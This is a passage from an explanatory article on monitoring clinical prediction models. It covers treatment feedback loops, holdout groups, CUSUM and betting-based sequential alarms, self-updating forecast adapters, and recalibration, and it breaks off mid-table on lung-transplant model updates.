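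- Time-constant selection bias: the untreated may differ from other patients with the same score, but always by the same amount. If patients who score 25% and get no call have always returned at a rate of 20%, a rise to 26% still reveals an increase of 6 points.

If the model is also updating, the hospital must use separate patients for updating and for monitoring.

The researchers simulated clinicians who trusted the model to different degrees. At one extreme, treatment did not depend on the score. At the other, clinicians treated nearly everyone who scored above 50% and almost nobody who scored below it. When risk changed most among high-risk patients, heavy reliance on the model substantially delayed the alarm, because few of these patients remained untreated. When risk changed equally at both ends of the scale, reliance made little difference.

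Feng and colleagues also broke the assumption of constant bias by making clinicians rely more on a factor that the monitor had no data on. In the worst case, when this happened at the same time as the change in risk, the monitor's chance of detecting the change dropped by 30%. They consider this timing unlikely, since clinicians would have to know exactly when the model began to fail. However, a single event such as a pandemic can change patients' risks and clinicians' habits together.

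Their case study may be an example. They trained a model of nausea and vomiting after surgery on records from January 2018 to May 2019, locked it, and simulated monitoring from December 2019. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. With a false-alarm probability of 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, and its results suggested that the change had begun in May. The pandemic had altered which patients had surgery and how healthy they were, but the anaesthesia department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, which could have changed who was left untreated. The alarm was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove on its own that the model had become less accurate.

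Feng and colleagues then retrained the model after every 10 patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and the rest for monitoring. The AUC had fallen to 0.59 early in the pandemic but recovered to 0.63, and the monitor detected no change in calibration. The lack of a detected change is weaker evidence than it seems, because splitting the data delayed the start of monitoring until October 2020.

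### Weighting by the chance of treatment

A monitor can also use untreated patients to stand in for similar treated patients. If the nurse telephones 90% of patients with a certain profile, each one she doesn't telephone counts as ten. This is inverse propensity weighting, and it corrects measures such as average accuracy, which the method above can't handle. It requires conditional exchangeability and positivity, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. If the nurse telephones everyone with a high score, there are no untreated high-scoring patients to weight. This is most likely to happen when the score is accurate and staff follow it closely.

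*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares weighting with an alternative, using a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. A clinician who sees the score can book a follow-up appointment five days after discharge or not, and the model predicts the patient's risk under each choice. Two of the paper's three monitoring criteria use the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who are not. If clinicians mostly book appointments for patients with high scores, the uncorrected PPV is too low and the uncorrected NPV is too high.

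| Criterion | What should stay true | Assumptions with ordinary records | Assumptions with randomised treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | PPV and NPV stay above set limits | Exchangeability and positivity | Positivity, which the design can ensure |
| Subgroup accuracy | PPV and NPV stay above set limits in each chosen subgroup | Exchangeability and positivity | Positivity, which the design can ensure |
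| No overconfidence | Predicted risks are not much more extreme than true risks in any subgroup | Exchangeability | None |

If the hospital uses ordinary records, then for the two accuracy criteria it must also spend a period before monitoring starts learning which patients its clinicians treat. The overconfidence criterion needs neither this period nor any weights, because it compares each outcome with the risk the model predicted for the treatment the patient received.

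In 12 simulated settings, the researchers tested all six combinations and a naive monitor that ignored treatment. In each setting, risk rose suddenly at the 500th time point. The settings differed in the size of the rise, whether it affected everyone or only a subgroup, and whether it affected patients with or without an appointment. The researchers set each corrected monitor to limit false alarms to 10% over 4,000 time points.

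The naive monitor was the fastest to detect the change when risk rose for everyone, but only because the model's introduction had already lowered the observed PPV. In some other settings it was among the slowest. Of the corrected monitors, the one using the overconfidence criterion was consistently the most likely to detect the change, and its advantage was largest when the change was small or confined to few patients. Randomising treatment left fewer patients without an appointment, so it slowed detection when the change affected those patients and sped it up when the change affected patients with an appointment.

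Feng and colleagues conclude that monitoring overconfidence from ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model. One drawback is that an alarm may come from a small subgroup for which the model was badly calibrated from the start. The comparison also doesn't show how the monitors perform when exchangeability fails, and a hospital can't check whether exchangeability holds from its own records.

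### Recording who acted on the score

Both of these methods require a record of who received treatment. The invented hospital can easily log the nurse's calls, but a doctor who sees a high score and keeps the patient in for another day may not record why. Most UK health services lack the digital systems to record such interventions, according to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024). Even a complete record of treatments would not show how far a score influenced a surgeon's decision to operate. For the same reason, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reject the shortcut of counting patients who were scored but not treated as if they had never been scored.

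*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of these remedies, also lists a method for detecting whether the model or something outside it caused a shift in the data. Withholding the score from some people is a more direct way to find out.

### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a set of people for whom staff deliberately don't use the score. They can have any treatment their doctors choose, so their outcomes show f, the risk under usual care. For monitoring, the hospital can calculate their scores once the 30 days are over and compare them with the outcomes. If it picks the group at random, the comparison requires neither exchangeability nor a record of who acted on the score. The difference in outcomes between the group and everyone else also measures the effect of using the score.

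If a hospital withholds the score from 5% of its 20,000 patients a year, it collects 1,000 outcomes. If 10% of these patients have the event, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is nearly 2 points either way, so the hospital could detect a rise from 10% to 14% but not one from 10% to 11%. Halving the error would take 4,000 patients. Only about 100 patients in the group would have the event, half the number suggested for a calibration curve. The estimate is even less precise for the patients who matter most, those who score above the threshold. If 150 of the 1,000 do and 30% of them have the event, the standard error of their rate is 3.7 points.

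Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the number of people needed to detect whether predictions change outcomes at all. With two equal groups whose event rates are p₀ and p₁, and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

If calls reduce returns among high scorers from 30% to 20%, n is 144. If the score reduces returns among all patients from 12% to 11%, n is about 7,800. These are minimums, because at this size the expected difference only just reaches significance and the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires roughly twice as many people. Small effects can therefore go unnoticed even in a large hospital.

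A holdout group works only if the score doesn't influence its members' care indirectly. Doctors who have seen thousands of scores may learn which patients the model flags and treat unscored patients accordingly. Withholding the score from whole hospitals or wards reduces this problem, but a few hospitals may not represent the rest.

### The objection to withholding a useful score

In a clinical trial, doctors may randomise patients because they don't know which treatment is better, but a hospital that uses a score presumably believes that it helps. If the nurse's calls prevent a third of readmissions, withholding the score from 150 high scorers causes about 15 avoidable ones a year. These patients usually haven't agreed to this, and Chislett and colleagues note that a patient who knew a score was available could reasonably expect to have it. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choice,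 but volunteers differ from other patients, so their outcomes would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives can do more harm. A holdout group confines the cost to its members, while a score that nobody can correctly update becomes inaccurate for everyone. They choose the size n of the group, in a population of N, by minimising the total cost

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

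where k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per person with a score fitted to n held-out people. A larger group makes the score more accurate for others but leaves more people without it. They applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent, using synthetic data made to resemble the original. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was 10,271, or 2.6%. A second method of estimation gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They advise erring on the large side, because costs can rise faster when the group is too small. Under their assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a health service four times as large needs to withhold the score from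 only half the percentage of patients.

This reasoning adds up harms across the population, but some harms are unacceptable whatever the total. SPARRA predicts emergency admission over the next year for patients in Scotland, and family doctors treat its score as one consideration among many. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout group is defensible there because withholding the score does little immediate harm. They would reject one for the Epic sepsis model, even with consent, because it updates its prediction every 15 minutes for patients who may need treatment at once. Unfortunately, an inaccurate score is also most dangerous in such cases. A hospital that uses a sepsis model therefore has to rely on the methods for ordinary records, whose assumptions it can't fully check.

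A hospital could reduce the burden on individuals by drawing a new group at random each year, so that nobody goes without the score for long. This spreads the harm more fairly but doesn't reduce the total. If last year's calls still keep some patients in the new group healthy, the score also still has some influence on their outcomes.

The hospital could also randomise only near the decision threshold. The nurse would telephone everyone above 25% and nobody below 15%, and software would decide at random whether she calls those in between. The benefit of a call is most doubtful for these patients, so leaving some of them out is easier to justify. The outcomes of those left out would show whether a score of 20% is still accurate, but not whether a score of 60% is, because the nurse would still telephone every patient with that score.

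## Setting an alarm for falling accuracy

Once outcomes arrive, the invented hospital can compare them with its scores every week, but it needs a rule for when a gap is large enough to act on. The simplest rule Guan and colleagues describe is to raise an alarm when current accuracy falls below the accuracy at validation by more than a preset margin. The margin is hard to choose because weekly figures vary by chance. The hospital discharges about 385 patients a week. If each has a 12% chance of returning, it should expect about 46 returns, but 40 or 52 would not be unusual.

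Suppose the hospital sets its limit at a return rate of 14.7%, which the weekly rate exceeds by chance in 5% of weeks. This is a reasonable test for a single week, but the probability that 52 independent weeks all stay below the limit is 0.95⁵², or about 7%. In a year when nothing changes, the hospital therefore has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm and should expect two or three.

The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 52 weeks. This raises the weekly limit to about 17.1% and makes false alarms rare. But if the true return rate rises to 14%, each week has only about a 4% chance of exceeding the limit, so the alarm takes about six months on average to go off. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrate both problems by simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*.

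The rise is detectable much earlier. In eight weeks at 14%, about 431 patients return instead of the expected 370, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The weekly rule misses this gap because it tests each week separately.

### Control charts

Manufacturers developed control charts to tell a fault in a process from its ordinary variation. Hospitals already use these charts to check the quality of care, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends applying them to prediction models too. A Shewhart chart plots each new figure against fixed limits, so it is good at catching single outliers. To catch a lasting change, the hospital needs a chart that adds up evidence over time, such as a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart.

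A CUSUM compares a normal event rate θ₀ with a worse rate θ₁ that the hospital wants to detect. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the formula. After each patient,

S_new = max(0, S_old + W)

where W is ln(θ₁/θ₀) if the patient has the event and ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) if not. With θ₀ at 12% and θ₁ at 16%, each return raises the sum by 0.288 and each patient who stays at home lowers it by 0.047. At a true rate of 12%, the sum tends to fall and keeps going back to zero. At 16%, it climbs by about 0.007 per patient. Because the sum can't go below zero, a long good period doesn't build up credit that would delay a later alarm.

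The alarm limit determines the average run lengths, which are the average numbers of patients before a false alarm and before a true one. By a standard approximation, a limit of 5 gives the invented hospital a false alarm a little less than once a year and detects a rise to 16% after about 600 patients. A limit of 7 reduces false alarms to one every eight to ten years but takes about 900 patients to detect the same rise. The higher limit is clearly better here, since it delays detection by less than a week. For a smaller hospital or a rarer outcome, the 300 extra patients could mean a delay of months.

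An alarm limit that works in one place may fail in another. *KAISEN* (2026) used a CUSUM to monitor fairness between patient groups and tried three alarm limits in 48 runs. In some cohorts the chart missed real changes but gave almost no false alarms, while in others it gave false alarms but missed no changes. The paper therefore recommends no default limit and advises hospitals to choose a target false-alarm rate in advance, set the limit using data from their own patients, and reset it when their patient population changes.

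A chart of the return rate also raises an alarm if the hospital opens a ward for the elderly and returns go up, even if the model predicted every one of those risks correctly. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) solves this with a CUSUM that compares each outcome with its predicted probability. The user states in advance which miscalibration to look for. Suppose the hospital looks for the error in the earlier example, where a score of 10% should have been 14%, and assumes that all log-odds are off by the same amount. A return by a patient with a score of 10% then raises the sum by 0.34, but a return by a patient with a score of 60% raises it by only 0.14, because the predicted probability was already high. If the 60% patient stays at home, the sum falls by 0.25.

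### Tests that allow continuous checking

A control chart limits the average rate of false alarms, while a sequential test limits the probability of ever having one, no matter how often the hospital checks or how long it continues.

Podkopaev and Ramdas build such a test for a rise in a model's error rate. The hospital first calculates an upper bound on the original error rate from labelled cases. As outcomes arrive, it updates a lower bound on the current error rate, using a formula that keeps the bound valid however often it is checked. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the hospital chooses. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 original cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm therefore required a lower bound more than about 7.5 points above the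 original measured error.

The tolerance lets the test separate harmful changes from harmless ones, which the input-drift tests described earlier can't do. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the digits. Moving the digits sideways looks like the mildest distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently raised the network's error beyond the tolerance. The test works even if the error rate drifts and outcomes arrive late, but it assumes that cases are independent.

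When the error rate can drift, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it can be slow to raise an alarm. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for two years, and then 20%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average takes another two years to reach the 15% limit. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) needs fewer true outcomes but tracks the same average.

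### Betting on the next error

Another kind of sequential test is based on a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model's errors are getting larger. For each new error, the software calculates p, roughly the share of earlier errors that were at least as large. An error larger than 99% of the earlier ones has a p of about 0.01. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

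The software then multiplies the wealth by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. An error with a p of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, one with a p of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and the smallest error so far halves it. Averaged over all values of p, the factor is 1, so the bet is fair. Two errors in a row with a p of 0.01 raise the wealth from 1 to 25.

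Under Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, wealth in a fair game of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If many gamblers played and each stopped on reaching 20, their average wealth couldn't exceed 1, because the game is fair. If more than 1 in 20 of them reached 20, the average would be above 1, because nobody can go into debt and offset those winnings. A hospital that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm. Raising the alarm at 100 instead lowers this limit to 1%.

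The guarantee covers false alarms but not how soon the test detects a real change. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), which uses a betting test, notes that stronger assurances would need assumptions about the kind of shift. A long quiet period also delays detection, because the test's wealth shrinks while errors remain ordinary. With ε at 0.5, typical wealth after 50 ordinary errors is below one ten-thousandth of its starting value, and all of that loss must be recovered before the test can raise an alarm.

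The remedy is to keep starting new tests, so that one always begins near the change. This weakens the guarantee, which then covers only the average number of cases before the first false alarm. That average is at least as large as the alarm threshold. A threshold of 20 would guarantee the hospital an average of only 20 patients before a false alarm, less than half a day's discharges. To guarantee an average of one year, the hospital needs a threshold of 20,000.

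### One error stream for updating and monitoring

A self-updating model already calculates its errors to learn from them, so its developer may want to use the same errors in a betting test. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Premise Is the Problem* whether Ville's guarantee still holds when the same errors are used for both learning and testing.

They used three forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, and kept them frozen. They gave each one an adapter, a small program that corrects the model's forecasts and keeps learning. The adapter estimates a slope and an intercept for every step of the forecast, much as recalibration does for a risk score. They tested all 15 combinations of the three models with five public data streams: two of oil temperature in electrical transformers, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic.

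At each time step, the model forecast the next 96 values. When the outcomes arrived, the software used the 96 errors to update the adapter and also combined them into one score. It passed the score to a betting test, which raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20. After an alarm, the adapter learned faster for the next 50 steps, on the assumption that conditions had changed.

The researchers ran three versions of this system on unaltered data, and all 135 runs raised at least one alarm. The alarms weren't necessarily false, since real weather and traffic do change. The researchers therefore ran the textbook version of the test on simulated data in which nothing changed. In one setting, each forecast got 96 fresh outcomes, while in the other, successive forecasts shared outcomes, as real forecasts do. If the guarantee held, at most about 3 of 60 runs should have reached a wealth of 20.

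| What calculated the scores | Fresh outcomes for each forecast | Shared outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A scorer that knew the true values | 2 or 3 of 60 runs | 58 or 59 of 60 runs |
| The learning adapter | 1 or 2 of 60 runs | 54 or 55 of 60 runs |

The overlap between forecasts was enough to break the test's guarantee, even without any learning. A forecast made at noon covers the next 96 values, and one made a step later covers 95 of the same values. A single outlier therefore raises 96 scores in a row. The test bets on each score as if it were new evidence, so one outlier multiplies its wealth many times.

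Han and colleagues prove that such scores can't be exchangeable, meaning equally likely to occur in any order. Exchangeability requires every pair of scores to be related in the same way. Two scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, so neighbouring scores are almost perfectly correlated, while scores 96 steps apart are independent.

The invented hospital scores each patient once, at discharge, so its outcomes don't overlap like this. But if a hospital recalculates sepsis risk every 15 minutes, one case of sepsis can count as the outcome of dozens of predictions. Epidemics and seasons can also make neighbouring patients' outcomes resemble each other.

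Using only every 96th score removes the overlap, and Han and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee for the scorer given the true values. They have no such proof for the adapter, whose scores still depend on earlier outcomes through what it has learned. On the real streams, testing every 96th score reduced the number of runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11, mostly because the test had 96 times fewer chances to raise one.

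Learning can also cause false alarms without overlap. In another simulation without drift, the adapter was still estimating how noisy the data were when monitoring began. Its initial estimate was too high, so its errors looked small relative to the expected noise. As the estimate improved, the scores rose, and the test raised an alarm in all 60 runs. When the researchers held the noise estimate constant, only 1 to 3 runs had an alarm. Letting the adapter learn for 2,000 steps before monitoring, instead of 500, eliminated the alarms. On the real streams, however, all 45 runs still raised alarms when the estimate was held constant.

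### How adaptation hides a change

An alarm can also fail to go off after a real change. Han and colleagues shifted every outcome in the last 40% of the test data by a constant amount. On every stream except weather, the adapter's error score jumped at first. Within 96 steps, the adapter had learned the shift, and its score returned to about its old level or lower. The frozen model's score stayed at 14 to 17 times its old level for at least 2,000 steps.

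They ran a restarting betting test with a threshold of 400 on both sets of errors. Within 960 steps of the change, the test raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and in none on the adapter's. It also raised no alarms in that period on the frozen model's errors when there had been no change. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) shows a similar effect in image recognition. The test's wealth reached 10²⁰⁰ when a model was given corrupted photographs and did not adapt, but levelled off when the model adapted.

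If the change is real, the adapter has worked as intended. On the streams other than weather, its error after the shift was 16% to 73% of the frozen model's. But someone should still know that the world has changed, because other systems may depend on the same facts. And if the shift came from a faulty sensor, the adapter has learned the fault, and its small errors show only that its predictions match the sensor's readings.

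A frozen reference is an unchanged copy of the original model that runs alongside the updated one. The best reason to keep one is that learning can't reduce its errors, so a lasting change stays visible in them.

A frozen reference doesn't restore the statistical guarantee, though, because the frozen models' forecasts overlap too. The textbook test reached its threshold on their errors in all 45 real runs, even without an adapter. When Han and colleagues used only every 96th error and a restarting test, an alarm came after the point of change in 43 of 45 runs with an added change, but also after the same point in 8 of 45 runs without one. The alarm is still useful, but its false-alarm rate has to be measured because the theory doesn't guarantee it.

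### Whether the adapter was worth having

Whether adapting improved on the frozen models' forecasts depended on when the adapter received the outcomes. In one test, it received all 96 outcomes as soon as it had made a forecast, which is impossible in practice because they lie in the future. With this advantage, it beat the frozen model in 12 of 15 combinations of model and stream.

Han and colleagues then tried two realistic schedules. In the first, the adapter received each value as it occurred, and in the second, it waited until the forecast period was over. It did worse than the frozen model in 14 of 15 combinations on the first schedule and in all 15 on the second. Its error was typically 34% higher on the first and 60% higher on the second.

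A developer who tests a self-updating model on old records can easily make the same mistake, because the records already include the outcomes. In its test, the invented hospital would have to withhold each outcome from the model until 30 days after discharge. Otherwise, the model could score better by using outcomes that won't be available yet in live use.

Under the slower schedule, another published method, ORCA, beat the frozen model on all 12 combinations that didn't involve weather, typically reducing the error by 6% to 24% depending on the stream. Even a simple regression that predicted the frozen model's errors did slightly better than no correction on those 12. The losses therefore reflect this adapter rather than adapting in general, and the study covers only 96-step forecasts on five streams. But the adapter's developers would not have noticed the losses without a frozen model to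 compare it with.

### Alarm responses that made things worse

An alarm that triggers a software response can do harm even when it correctly detects a change. In the weather data, a disturbance lasted three time steps. Part of the alarm's response, called the soft reset, sharply increased the adapter's uncertainty about what it had learned, so that it would learn faster. When outcomes arrived immediately, the errors of two of the three models grew so large on every repetition that the researchers had to stop the runs. Removing the soft reset reduced such failures from 60 of 450 runs to 1.

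Realistic delays made total failure rare, but the response still increased the error. The table gives average squared errors on the weather data under the slower realistic schedule, with the adapter's figures averaged over 20 runs.

| Forecasting model | Frozen | Adapter alone | Adapter with alarm | With alarm but no soft reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.16 | 5.75 | 8.74 | 2.33 |
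| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 1.63 | 0.32 |

In a simulation with known change points, the adapter recovered more slowly with the alarm meant to speed up its recovery than without it. This happened on all three repetitions, and the adapter's error was roughly four times as large with the alarm.

Ignoring surprising data can also make predictions less accurate. Han and colleagues tested a filter that reduces or skips the update when an error is extreme. In theory it should have treated 0.1% of ordinary cases as extreme, but it typically did so in 34%. It protected the adapter well against isolated bad values, but when the outcomes shifted permanently, it kept rejecting the new values. When outcomes were available immediately, the error after the largest shift was almost nine times that of an adapter without the filter.

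They also tried two responses to an alarm based on the frozen model's errors. One paused the adapter's learning for 480 steps but kept using its corrections. The other paused learning and used the frozen model's forecasts instead. Under the slower realistic schedule, switching to the frozen model reduced the error by about 30% when the outcomes were temporarily corrupted, but doubled it after a real, lasting change. Pausing learning but keeping the corrections increased the error by 10% in the first case and 3% in the second. The alarm could not distinguish the two cases, and no automatic response was best in both.

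### A procedure for monitoring a self-updating model

If the hypothetical hospital lets its readmission model update itself, it should keep a frozen copy of the original and record both models' scores for every patient. The nurse should see only the updated model's score. A chart of the frozen model's calibration shows whether patients' risks have changed. Comparing both models on the same patients shows whether updating helps. This requires fewer patients than comparing one month with another, because a bad winter affects both models. The nurse's calls prevent some of the readmissions that the updated model predicted, so the comparison unfairly favours the frozen model unless the hospital makes it in a holdout group.

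The hospital should also set aside a random share of patients whose outcomes are used only to monitor the model, not to update it. Feng and colleagues, in their study of treated patients, simulated a monitor that used separate data and aimed for a 10% false-alarm rate in an unchanging population. For a continually retrained logistic regression, the alarm rate was close to 10% when the monitor measured errors in probability and 16% when it measured them in log-odds. For a more flexible model, the rates were 19% and 24%. Some of the flexible model's alarms were real, because retraining had at times made its calibration slightly worse. The monitor should use each outcome only once, so a hospital that scores patients repeatedly needs to pick one prediction per patient. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) offers a test for adapting models that doesn't need outcomes, but like other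 label-free methods, it can't replace a test that uses them.

Before switching the alarm on, the hospital can test it on past records, with every outcome hidden for 30 days. Running it on records from a stable period shows how many false alarms to expect. The hospital can also artificially raise some patients' risk in the records to see how long the alarm takes to detect the change. It can then set the alarm's limit by weighing the harm from late detection against the work of investigating false alarms.

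Any automatic response needs the same kind of test, on at least three sets of records: one with no change, one with a week of wrongly recorded outcomes, and one with a lasting change. If the response does worse than no response on any of them, the alarm should notify people without changing the model. Pausing updates while they investigate is often a sensible first step, because the next update could fit the model to recording errors. But if the change is real, a pause delays a needed update, so the hospital should set a time limit for the investigation.

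Finally, the hospital needs separate charts for groups of patients, such as those with heart failure or those over 80, because average accuracy can stay level while accuracy for one group falls. Each added chart can raise false alarms, so if ten groups each have a 5% chance of one, the total chance could be as high as 50%. With betting tests, the hospital can bring the total back to 5% by raising each group's threshold from 20 to 200. Lack of data is a harder problem, because a group that makes up 5% of patients takes 20 times as long as the whole hospital to produce the same number of outcomes. For the smallest groups, a yearly review of individual cases may find a problem sooner than any chart.

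## Diagnosing the cause and updating on a schedule people manage

When the alarm goes off, the people responsible for the hypothetical hospital's model have evidence that its scores no longer match outcomes, but they don't yet know how large the error is, what caused it or how long it will last. In human-managed updating, they confirm the alarm, look for the cause, choose the smallest adequate correction, test it, release it and set a date for the next review.

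### Confirming the alarm

An alarm often goes off when bad luck adds to a real change, so the outcomes that triggered it tend to exaggerate the error. The hospital should measure the error again on other patients. It can use the roughly 1,640 patients who went home in the 30 days before the alarm, because the chart has not yet used their outcomes. If their scores average 12%, the standard error of their return rate is about 0.8 percentage points, so a real rise to 16% will show up clearly in this group, but a rise to 12.5% won't.

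While these outcomes come in, staff can read the files of a few dozen returning patients to see whether the returns were unplanned, and compare recent inputs with the original charts. If a clerk has started counting planned returns as unplanned, the hospital should correct the records and leave the model unchanged.

### The case against reflexive recalibration

Once the error is confirmed, the quickest response is to re-estimate the intercept. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to making this or any other mathematical adjustment in response to miscalibration without considering its causes, a practice they call reflexive recalibration.

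Researchers have often treated the Framingham model of heart disease this way. Its developers used data from a mostly white population, and it later overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. The researchers who found this replaced the model's average risk factors and disease rate with those of each group, but did not discuss why the errors arose. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that changing the intercept for one ethnic group is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race, which needs a strong causal justification.

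Their main example is a model that predicts whether cancer will come back after surgery. Hospital A develops the model, and Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it to its own patients. The cause is a difference in how the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours. Which version is better depends on facts about pathology:

| Situation | Better model |
|---|---|
| Hospital A's approach is typical and B's is unusual | The original, in most hospitals |
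| Hospital B's approach is typical and A's is unusual | The recalibrated model, in most hospitals |
| Both approaches are common | Whichever matches the hospital's own approach |
| Three approaches are common | One of three models, including a new one for the third approach |
| Hospital B is about to adopt A's approach | The original, even at Hospital B |

In the first case, the recalibrated model does harm at other hospitals that adopt it, but not at Hospital B while its pathologists keep their approach. The last case matters more to a hospital maintaining its own model, because there the recalibrated model fails on the patients it was meant for.

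Suppose that 30% of Hospital A's patients with a grade 3 tumour have a recurrence. Hospital B's pathologists also give grade 3 to some milder tumours, so only 20% of their grade 3 patients have a recurrence. Recalibration correctly lowers the predicted risk of these patients to 20%. A month later, Hospital B adopts A's grading and the milder tumours become grade 2. The patients who still get grade 3 have a 30% risk, but the recalibrated model predicts 20%. If doctors offer further treatment only when the predicted risk is at least 25%, these patients will not be offered it.

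One of Hospital B's pathologists could have said that the correction would soon be wrong. No calibration test could have shown this, because the data from before the switch would have looked the same if no switch had been coming.

Suppose the invented hospital's scores predict 120 returns per 1,000 patients, and 160 patients come back. A bad winter or the permanent closure of a nearby rehabilitation clinic could cause this. Both could produce the same calibration curve and new intercept, but the hospital should remove the correction in spring only if the winter was the cause.

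### Looking for the cause

Swaminathan and colleagues collected published cases in which researchers tried to explain a model's miscalibration. The table lists five of them, with the response each explanation would suggest.

| What the model predicts | Error | Proposed explanation | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium in intensive care | Risks too high | Units differed in whom they admitted and how they sedated patients | Recalibrate for units with similar practices |
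| Prostate cancer | Risks too low | The original trial recorded every family history, but clinical records may note only serious ones | Re-estimate the weight for family history, or record it as the trial did |
| Atrial fibrillation | Risks too low | Developers used a community population, and an academic hospital applied the model to high-risk patients | Recalibrate for high-risk settings |
| Chronic cardiometabolic disease | Risks too high | The new study defined cardiovascular disease differently | Use the original definition |
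| Dementia | Low risks too low, high risks too high | The original patients were younger, and the effects of weight and cholesterol vary with age | Re-estimate the weights |

Correcting the intercept would have been the wrong response in at least two of these cases. In the dementia study, the predictions were still too extreme after researchers refit the intercept.

Knowing the cause also helps other hospitals. Some researchers recommend validating and adjusting a model separately at every site, but about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these have fewer than five beds. A unit that small may take years to collect enough outcomes to do this. But if clinicians record only serious family histories, the weight for family history probably needs to be larger at every hospital that relies on such records, and the hospitals don't each have to discover this.

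The invented hospital could start by finding out when the error began and which patients it affects. An error that began suddenly on the day of a software update suggests a recording fault. An error confined to heart-failure patients suggests a change in their care, while a similar error at every level of risk is more consistent with a change in the overall rate. Staff should also list what else changed around that time and check how many patients the nurse telephoned. If she was away for a month, returns may have risen because nobody made the calls.

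### When the cause stays unclear

One objection is that investigations take time and often fail. Swaminathan and colleagues concede that finding the causes requires expertise and good data, which hospitals may not have. In one of their own examples, the cardiometabolic model was developed with data from 1989 to 2005, but the study that found its predictions too high ran from 2004 to 2012, when more people took statins and blood-pressure drugs. The error could therefore come from wider treatment, which would call for recalibration, or from the different definition of disease, which wouldn't. Most of the explanations in these cases are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately.

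Delaying recalibration can also harm patients. If a score of 10% should be 14%, and all log-odds are off by the same amount, then everyone who scores between 14.6% and 20% has a true risk above the nurse's threshold but gets no call. Suppose this is 80 of every 1,000 patients, or about 130 a month. About 30 of those 130 will be readmitted, and if calls prevent a third of readmissions, each month of investigation leads to about 10 readmissions that calls would have prevented. Recalibrating by mistake would lead to about 130 unnecessary calls a month, which is much less serious.

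In this case, once the hospital has ruled out a fault in the records, it should correct the scores first and investigate afterwards. It can set the correction to expire after a fixed period, such as three months, when the old intercept returns unless somebody has a reason to keep the new one. Correcting first protects patients during the investigation, and the expiry date keeps a temporary change, such as the bad winter, from altering the model permanently. For a score that helps decide who has surgery, a mistaken correction could do as much harm as the original error, so the case for investigating first is much stronger.

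Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration itself, and they argue that even partly understanding the cause of an error can improve the correction. For example, a hospital that knows only that the error is confined to one ward can leave scores in other wards unchanged.

### Choosing the smallest adequate correction

Statistical tests can help choose between recalibrating a model and re-estimating its weights. The closed testing procedure compares how well a fully refitted model explains recent outcomes against three alternatives, in order: the current model, the current model with a corrected intercept, and the current model with a corrected intercept and slope. It selects the first alternative that the refitted model doesn't significantly outperform. If the refitted model significantly outperforms all three, the procedure selects the refitted model.

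Schnellinger and colleagues compared this procedure with four fixed policies on the lung-transplant model. They fitted the model to 2,853 US patients who had a transplant between 2007 and 2009, 17.8% of whom died within a year. They then updated it using data from 10,948 transplants performed between 2010 and 2015, after which 13.2% of patients died within a year. For each update, they used only the outcomes recorded since the previous one, and they tested each version on the next group of patients. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths.

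The table gives results for updates every quarter and every two years. A lower Brier score is better, and the calibration slope should be 1.

| Policy | Brier score, quarterly | AUC, quarterly | Slope, quarterly | Brier score, two-yearly | Slope, two-yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.114 | 0.76 |
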